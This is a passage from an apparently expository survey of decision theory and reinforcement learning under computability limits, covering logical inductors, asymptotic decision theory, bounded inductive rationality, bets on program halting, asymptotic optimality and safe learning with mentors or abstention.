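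Let ε be 0.01. If the inductor predicts correctly, an agent that takes the 5 on 99% of days averages about 104, and one that takes the 10 on 99% of days averages about 11. But the exploring agent learns to take the 10, even if it starts out taking the 5 almost every day, with Pₙ at 0.99. On ordinary days it then receives 5 + 99 = 104. On the rare days when it explores, Pₙ is still 0.99 because the inductor did not predict the exploration, so it receives 10 + 99 = 109. It learns that the 10 is worth 5 more and takes it more often. As Pₙ falls to 0.01, the payoffs fall to 6 and 11, but the 10 is still worth 5 more, so the agent ends up taking it nearly every day and missing the large reward.

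The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the agent's exploratory defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they earn a higher payoff and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this, but the agent still treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own.

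This difficulty disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to predict when the agent will explore. In the same game, the agent would then receive 105 whenever it took the 5 and 10 whenever it took the 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

### A reward for what the agent would have done

Garrabrant's second problem defeats exploration even with a powerful predictor. Each day there is a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns b before it acts. The predictor does not know b, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent receives the number it takes, and if b = 1, it also receives 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

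| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0 and the 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The agent learns b before it acts. If b = 0, its payoff is the number it takes, so the 10 is better. If b = 1, nothing it does now changes what it would have done with b = 0, so the 10 is better again. It converges to taking the 10 on nearly all days and averages about 10. Its estimates are accurate, so further exploration only confirms them. If it had to act before learning b, it would find that taking the 5 yields 55 on average and taking the 10 yields 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

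Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. For example, someone who knows no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. The problem also makes the agent unstable, because before it learns b, it would prefer to commit to taking the 5 when b = 0, or to replace its decision rule with one that does so.

An updateless agent would choose the third policy in the table by using its prior probabilities for b instead of what it has since learned. But a logical inductor has no prior to return to, because its beliefs do not come from updating a fixed prior. In 2017, Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updatelessness with logical induction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of updateless decision theory and sketches conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

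### Choosing between models of the world

*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT) avoids both conditional contracts and exploration. In their place it uses a finite list of *embedders*, which are candidate models of how the agent's choices lead to utilities. Each one is a function that takes a strategy and returns a utility, possibly with some randomness. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the procedure, which also needs a finite list of strategies and a series of tolerances δₙ that tends to 0. Each day, ADT does the following:

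1. Keep each model that passes a "reality filter". A model passes if the utility it gives when ADT itself is the strategy is, in expectation, within δₙ of the utility that the inductor expects ADT to receive in reality.
2. For each model that passes, find the strategy with the highest expected utility in that model.
3. Use the model whose best strategy has the highest expected utility, and do what that strategy does.

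Suppose that in the problem of the 5 and the 10, the list contains three models:

| Model | Utility of the 5 | Utility of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 |

If ADT has been taking the 5 and receiving 0.5, the reversed model fails the filter and the other two pass. The pessimistic model gives a utility of at most 0.5 and the true model gives 1, so ADT optimistically uses the true model and takes the 10. The pessimistic model then fails the filter too, and ADT settles on the 10. A wealthy trader cannot prevent this by betting against the 10, because the utility a model gives an action is the output of a program, which the inductor can learn whether or not the agent takes the action. Bets on that utility are therefore always settled.

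ADT's main success is with weak predictors. In one version of Newcomb's problem, action 2 earns $1,000, and the agent also receives $1,000,000 times the inductor's probability that it takes action 1. An exploring agent learns to take action 2 and ends up with about $1,000 a day. ADT should use a model that inserts the chosen strategy into both the action and the prediction. In that model, "always take action 1" is worth $1,000,000 and "always take action 2" is worth $1,000, so ADT settles on action 1 if it learns to use this model.

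That condition can fail if the list also contains a model that changes the action but not the prediction. Let q be the inductor's probability that ADT takes action 1. In the second model, action 2 is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which exceeds 1,000,000 when q is above 0.999. Both models pass the filter because both correctly predict what ADT itself receives. ADT therefore takes action 2 when q is above 0.999 and action 1 when q is below it. Like the program that does the opposite of its own forecast, it never settles, and q tends to 0.999. It still earns about $999,000 a day on average.

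Optimism is dangerous if there are infinitely many models. For example, a button might always give an electric shock, while for each n = 0, 1, 2, … ADT has a model in which the button gives a shock the first n times and a utility of 1 every time after that. Each shock rules out one model, but in the next model every later press gives 1, so ADT keeps pressing. ADT also optimises each choice separately, so it cannot plan a series of actions. It also does not solve *counterfactual mugging*, a problem closely related to Garrabrant's known bit.

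### A false theorem and a repaired conjecture

Steps 2 and 3 amount to following the best strategy for a given model. The original paper on ADT claimed to prove that, in the long run, this rule does at least as well on average as every strategy on the list, but the *Improved Writeup* gives two counterexamples.

In the first, the agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as its opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent moves left with the same probability as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. The original rule randomises when strategies have equal value, so it goes left half the time and earns only ½. The proof had wrongly assumed that a mixture of strategies with equal value has the same value as each of them.

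The second counterexample is harder to avoid. A predictor forecasts which of two boxes the best-strategy rule will pick, and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. Let q be the inductor's probability that the rule picks the shiny box. The plain box is then worth 1,000q dollars on average, and the shiny box 10 + 1,000(1 − q). The rule picks whichever is worth more, so q tends to 0.505, where both are worth $505. But the box the rule picks never contains the $1,000, so the rule earns only 0.505 × 10 = $5.05 on average. An agent that always took the plain box would earn $505. The rule never settles on one box, and it keeps correctly rating the box it left as the better one.

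To exclude such cases, the writeup proposes requiring every model on the list to be *regret-free*. A model is regret-free if, within it, optimising for a different model would not improve the rule's expected performance. The writeup conjectures that under this condition, ADT eventually does as well as the best-strategy rule for any model that keeps passing the filter.

The game of chicken refutes this conjecture. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* had already argued that two ADT agents would crash, because each would choose a model in which the other driver sees its strategy and gives way. The *Improved Writeup* replied that a few crashes would make this model fail the filter. But *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reports that a different pair of models causes repeated crashes.

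To see how, suppose that swerving earns 0.5, going straight earns 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash earns 0. The agent can also swerve with probability 0.75. Its opponent is an identical agent. In the *copy* model, both drivers use the chosen strategy, each with its own random numbers. The best strategy is then to swerve with probability 0.75, which is worth

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.5625.

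In the *delusion* model, the other driver is an ordinary ADT agent whose behaviour does not depend on the strategy ADT chooses. If ADT always used the copy model, its opponent would swerve 75% of the time, so in the delusion model going straight would be worth 0.75. ADT would then switch to the delusion model and go straight. Its identical opponent would do the same, and they would crash.

If ADT uses the delusion model on a fraction q of days, going straight is worth 0.75(1 − q) in that model. At q = ¼ this is 0.5625, the same as the value in the other model, so ADT alternates unpredictably between the two. It crashes whenever it uses the delusion model and on one in 16 of the other days, which is about 30% of days in all. It averages 0.42, although the value in both models is 0.5625. Both models pass the filter, because both correctly predict what happens when the strategy is ADT itself.

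*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds a second filter. It compares the utility a model offers with what the agent can expect on days when it uses that model. For the delusion model, these are 0.5625 and 0. The filter multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent uses the model, so unreliable estimates about unused models do no harm. Here the result is ¼ × 0.5625 ≈ 0.14, which exceeds a small tolerance. The delusion model therefore fails, and ADT settles on the copy model and on swerving with probability 0.75.

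The post proves that, with this filter, ADT's average shortfall against the best-strategy rule for the true model tends to 0. The proof assumes that the list contains a true model that passes both filters, and that the inductor's expectations match the real utilities on average. The conjecture is thus false as first stated but true in this narrower form. It remains open whether the result extends to a list that grows over time, so that ADT could learn any suitable computable environment. The main obstacle is ensuring that the true model passes. The tolerance must not shrink faster than the inductor's errors, which, according to the post, may shrink uncomputably slowly. If they do, no program can compute a tolerance that tends to 0 slowly enough.

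### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without any values for untaken actions. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

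- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward minus the total promised on these tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which it promises more.

A BRIA cannot keep taking the 5. The hypothesis "take the 10" promises a reward of 1. If the agent's estimate stayed below 1, the agent would have to test this hypothesis, and the hypothesis's record would stay at 0 because the reward always equals the promised amount. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn 1 on average, so the share of rounds in which it takes the 10 tends to 1. The definition still allows the agent to test other options infinitely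 often, so its choices need not settle on the 10.

Promises are necessary because the agent may test hypotheses under unequal conditions. A program that always picks the best option can have a lower average reward than a worse program if the agent tests it only in rounds where every option is poor. Comparing each reward with the promise for that round corrects for this.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates the reward loses money whenever it wins. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so that even one with a low balance can eventually afford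 to compete. But the average amount that the agent hands out in allowances per round must tend to 0.

For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n i²) in each round n after round i. No balance falls below 0, so the agent's total estimates exceed its total rewards by at most the sum of all allowances, which is about 21 over the first million rounds. However, such small allowances make learning slow. Suppose one hypothesis takes the 5 and always bids 0.5, and the tenth hypothesis takes the 10 and promises 1. The tenth needs about 5 × 10²² rounds to save 0.5. Once it wins, it pays 0.5 and receives 1, and from then on it can bid the full 1. If the allowance is 1/(√n i²) instead, the tenth hypothesis needs only about 800 rounds, but the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds rises to about 3,300.

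### Which agents a program can run

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a program can list the hypotheses, and each one runs in O(g(t)) time in round t, then a program can run the auction in that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

The agent needs some time beyond the limit it sets for its hypotheses. Suppose it covered all hypotheses that run within the limit and also ran within the limit itself. A hypothesis could then run the agent, recommend an option that the agent does not take, and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, even though the promise would exceed the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below 1. So if the agent infinitely often had at least two options and an estimate below 1, it would not be a BRIA. By the same argument, no program can be a BRIA for all computable hypotheses.

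A program with a halting oracle can run the auction over all programs, using the oracle to skip those that will not return a bid in the current round. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on this agent's choice after any given history. The computable version of the agent, like a logical inductor, can only use a class of hypotheses weaker than itself.

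### Rewards that depend on the choice

A BRIA can also handle problems that seem to contradict themselves, such as the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. In this problem, one option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew both values and its own choice could never choose optimally, because the option it rejected would always be better. For a BRIA, the second option pays 0 every time it is taken, so the record of any hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than ½ keeps falling. The hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises ½ is accurate every time. The share of rounds in which the agent takes the first option therefore tends to 1.

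More generally, if a program can efficiently find an option that is sure to pay at least L when the agent takes it, a BRIA earns at least L on average in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, taking only the opaque box always yields the million, so the agent learns to do that. With Garrabrant's weak predictor, the theorem guarantees only 10. A hypothesis that recommends taking the 5 and promises 105 is accurate only in rounds where the predictor is already certain that the agent will take the 5.

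Many researchers who study repeated decisions instead require an agent to minimise *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what another option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can reduce what the agent earns. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is highest at p = 1, where it earns ¾ and has a regret of ¼. At p = 0 it has no regret, but it earns only ¼.

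When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each earns at least its *maximin* payoff in the long run, which is the most it can secure with a single fixed action whatever the other does. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), this is 1. The theory does not determine the outcome beyond this minimum. For every pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

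BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate, although each cares only about its reward in the current round. Suppose both cooperate in 98% of rounds and each estimate a reward of 1.9. In the remaining rounds, chosen at random, one player tests an action while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 3 earns only 1 on each test, so its record falls by 2. Each player's average reward is at least 1.96, so neither overestimates.

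Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to defect because its opponent doesn't foresee its exploratory defections, whereas here the opponent defects in exactly the rounds when the agent tests. The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that two agents running separate auctions would coordinate their tests this way. Other pairs of BRIAs take turns defecting against each other and average about 1.5 each. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' actions converge to a Nash equilibrium.

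## What an agent can safely do before its answer has settled

The learners in the last section can take a bad option, lose a little and choose again. An agent that takes an irreversible action can't choose again, so it matters whether the agent can know that its current guess is final.

### A button that works once

Suppose an agent may press a button once, at any time or never, and whether it should depends on a program e.

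If pressing is right exactly when program e halts, the agent can run e and press once it halts. It then never presses wrongly, and it eventually presses whenever it should. The only drawback is the delay, which no computable function of e bounds.

If pressing is right only when program e never halts, no waiting time works for every program, and neither does any other rule the agent can compute. By the recursion theorem, some program p runs the agent's rule on p's own number and halts if the agent presses, so pressing for p is always wrong. An agent that never presses wrongly must leave the button alone, but then p runs forever and pressing would have been right. The agent can still safely press for any program that a sound formal system proves will never halt. But this rule also has such a p, and the system cannot prove that p never halts.

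The third case is a condition that is only limit-computable, such as "exactly one of these two programs halts". Suppose the agent can permanently press the button or throw it away. If the first program halts at once and the second halts when the agent presses, pressing is wrong. If neither program halts until the agent throws the button away, and then only the first halts, throwing it away is wrong. The agent can be certain about some pairs, such as two programs that have already halted, but for others it can avoid error only by never pressing the button or throwing it away.

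An irreversible action is like a verdict that the agent can never take back, so an ordinary program can act in exactly the right cases only if the condition is verifiable with certainty. An agent with a halting oracle can handle all three kinds of condition.

### Betting that a program never halts

An agent that accepts some risk can do more. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a program never halts and loses 100 if it does. If the chance of halting is p, the expected gain is

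(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p,

so the agent should bet only if p is below 1/101, or about 0.99%. At p = 0.5% it expects to gain 0.495, and at p = 2% it expects to lose 1.02.

To compute p after watching the program run for t steps, the agent needs a prior probability that the program never halts, and a distribution of running times for programs that do. Suppose the prior probability is ½, and let S(t) be the share of halting programs that are still running after t steps. By Bayes's rule, p = S(t)/(1 + S(t)), so the agent should bet once S(t) is below 1/100. How long this takes depends on the assumed running times:

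| S(t) | Steps before betting |
|---|---|
| 2⁻ᵗ | 7 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 100 |
| 1/log₂(t + 2) | About 10³⁰ |

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume that running times follow a computable distribution. Under this assumption, an agent can compute, for any k, a waiting time after which the chance of halting is below 2⁻ᵏ. For this bet, k = 7 is enough. They defend the assumption by proving that a program of N bits that has run for more than about 2²ᴺ steps can halt only at certain times, which become ever sparser. This is weak support, because a particular program can be certain to halt at one of those times. For example, a short program can count to 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and then stop.

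The agent could instead use actual frequencies, for example by giving program e the weight 2⁻ᵉ, as in the definition of Ω. But then no program can compute a sufficient waiting time for every threshold. A waiting time is sufficient if the programs that halt after it have a total weight below the threshold, so a program that computed one for every threshold could approximate Ω to any precision, and Ω is not computable. For the single threshold 1/101, some fixed number of steps is enough, but there is no general method for finding such numbers.

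Both calculations treat the program as a random draw, although the agent has the program's text, which determines whether it halts. A logical inductor gives a computable probability for this particular program. If the inductor's theory proves that the program never halts, the probability of halting tends to 0 and the agent eventually bets. Without a proof, the probability may stay above 1/101 forever. It may also fall below 1/101 early on, even though the program later halts. The inductor's guarantees concern long series of bets, so they do not protect an agent that bets once, at the first opportunity. No probability protects the agent against the program p above, which halts exactly when the agent bets.

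A proof can be far more useful than waiting. Calude and Stay mention a program of 7,780 bits that tests the Riemann hypothesis and halts only if the hypothesis is false. Their threshold for a program of this length is more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps. A proof of the hypothesis would make it safe to bet that the program never halts, without running it.

### Errors that the agent can correct

Now suppose the agent chooses again every day and can reverse its choice. Each day it runs e for one more step, and until e halts, it acts as if e never will. If e halts on day 1,000, the agent changes its action only once, but it has been wrong on 999 days. Since the number of wrong days is always finite, the average loss per day tends to 0. However, no computable function of e bounds the number of wrong days.

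The agent can bound its errors in advance if each one rules something out. Suppose the right action on day n is f(n), for some function f on an effective list, and that the agent learns the right action at the end of each day. If f is tenth on the list, Gold's method of following the first function that fits makes at most nine errors, and at $50 each they cost at most $450. But the last error can come arbitrarily late, because two functions may agree for the first billion days. (The rule of switching only for a lead of more than ε has the same limitation for recursive AIXI, where a program can bound the remaining switches but not date them.)

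### Optimal in the limit

This agent learns the right action whatever it does. A reinforcement learner sees only the results of its own actions, so it has to explore. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for such a learner. Let V*(h) be the best achievable value after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. Both standards use the histories that the agent itself produces, and the agent must meet them in every environment of a given class:

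- A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*(h) − V(h) tends to 0 as the history h grows.
- A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of V*(h) − V(h) over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows.

The weak standard allows infinitely many serious errors, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time.

For the class of all deterministic computable environments, no computable policy meets even the weak standard. An environment can run the policy, give reward 0 for the action the policy chooses, and give reward 1 for any other. The best achievable value is then always 1, and the policy's value is always 0. Lattimore and Hutter thought it unlikely that random numbers would help, but left the question open. The earlier argument for unknown games shows that every policy that chooses between two actions with computable probabilities also fails the weak standard.

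An environment of this kind is about as complex as the policy that fails in it, and Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally so adversarial. If a program can list the environments in a smaller class, their policy for that class is computable given random numbers.

If the policy doesn't have to be computable, the results depend on the discounts. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discounts are computable. To see why, suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Action "up" gives a reward of ½ and action "down" gives 0. Taking three downs in a row loses 27% of the remaining value, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop doing it. Now change the environment so that, from that point on, three downs in a row make every further down give a reward of 1. The policy never finds this reward. It continues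 to get at most ½, although always choosing down would be worth 0.729.

A weakly optimal policy exists for discounts of this geometric kind. It usually acts optimally for the first environment on a list that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions. The bursts become long enough to uncover any reward that matters, but rare enough to take up a vanishing share of the time. This policy is uncomputable, partly because no program can always find the first environment that fits. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, however, some weakly optimal agent is limit-computable.

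If the discount at step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly optimal, not even an uncomputable one. Half of the remaining value at step t lies beyond step 2t, so a reward that takes t steps to unlock is still worth finding. But if the agent explores from step t to step 2t, it has spent half of its steps by then on exploring. Doing this infinitely often keeps its average down, but if it stops, it may miss the reward.

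An agent can meet the strong standard by exploring at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, but its expected loss of reward at each step tends to 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Under its prior, there is only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring tends to 0. Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that its discounting does not make it look further and further ahead over time.

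### Thompson sampling and recovery from mistakes

Thompson sampling needs no separate exploration schedule, because the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected shortfall from the optimal value, E[V*(h) − V(h)], tends to 0 in every environment of a countable class. The probability of falling short by more than any fixed ε therefore tends to 0.

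This does not make Thompson sampling strongly optimal. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the usual action pays ½, and a two-step detour might lead to a reward of 1. The detour could open at any later time, so the agent tries it infinitely often, though an attempt becomes less and less likely at any given step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value after the first step of each failed detour is at least 0.045 below the best achievable, because the agent continues when it should turn back. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

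*Regret* here is the difference between the agent's expected total reward over m steps and that of the best policy for those steps. It is *sublinear* if the average regret per step tends to 0. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment is *recoverable* and the discounts are positive, never increase, and do not make the agent farsighted too quickly. An environment is recoverable if an agent can behave as badly as possible until step t, act optimally afterwards, and have an expected value from step t onwards whose difference from that of an always-optimal agent tends to 0 as t grows.

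Recoverability depends on the discounts as well as the environment. Suppose that repairing a mistake takes ten steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 65% of the remaining value during the repair, however late the repair comes. If the discount at step t is instead e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks further ahead over time, and at step 1,000,000 it loses only about 0.5% during the same repair.

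Low regret does not imply optimality in the limit. An agent that takes a worthless action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise earns 1 per step, loses only 20 in its first million steps. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the best at each of those steps.

### How a trap defeats the guarantee

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while a risky action leads permanently to rewards of 1 in one world and 0 in another, and the agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in. If it takes the risky action in the bad world, the best achievable value falls to 0. The agent achieves that value, so it counts as optimal from then on, even though the safe action would have given it 0.5 more per step.

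An agent that always plays safe falls about 0.5 short of optimal in the good world. To be asymptotically optimal in both worlds, an agent must eventually take the risky action. Since it cannot tell the worlds apart, it must also take that action in the bad world, where it falls into the trap.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general version. They assume that the agent's rewards never stay close to the maximum forever, since an agent whose rewards did could stop exploring. Under this assumption, a strongly optimal agent tries everything infinitely often. If it keeps having recognisable opportunities to cause an event with at least some fixed probability, the event eventually happens. This applies to the agent's own destruction, so with probability 1 the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses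 such opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world could normally destroy itself. But their definition also covers an agent whose surroundings someone has made completely safe.

### Guarantees for a finite time

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the choice between two unknown permanent outcomes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learner can solve it without further assumptions. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. (The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues also proposes an agent with a mentor, but guarantees only that it does at least as well as the mentor in the limit.)

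In the method of Plaut and colleagues, a situation is a point in n-dimensional space. The agent predicts the mentor's action and takes it if the mentor took the same action in some situation within a distance ε. Otherwise it asks. Over T steps, with ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the expected number of wrong predictions is roughly T^(1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. If copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance, each error adds at most Lε. The total added risk of catastrophe is then about

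T^(1/(2n+2)) × L T^(−2/(2n+2)) = L T^(−1/(2n+2)),

which tends to 0 as T grows. The number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, these rates give:

| Dimensions | Added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor for help on about half of all steps, and the bound on added risk is too high to be useful. The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If the mentor makes poor choices, the agent learns to make them too.

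*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can safely abstain. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. Committing is good at one known input, and its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. An agent that commits in the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret if inputs can be far enough from the known one. If every input is at distance T from the known one, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because it has no safe way to find out whether committing is good.

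Their agent always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. Over a million rounds, it commits only to inputs within about 14 units, so its worst expected loss in a single round is about 14L. Its regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

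where σ measures the noise in the rewards. This is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the bound is slow to become useful. With one dimension and all constants set to 1, the first term is 1.9 million after a million rounds, which is worse than the guarantee for always abstaining. After a billion rounds it is about 43% of the number of rounds. Liaw and Plaut also note that an error in their model is irreparable only relative to a fixed T, because enough later rounds can outweigh any finite loss.

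Both methods rely on similar situations having similar results, which doesn't hold for the halting problem. Changing one character in a program can turn a loop that ends into one that never does. An agent that has bet correctly on a million programs therefore cannot use these bounds to judge the next one, even if its text is almost the same as an earlier program's.
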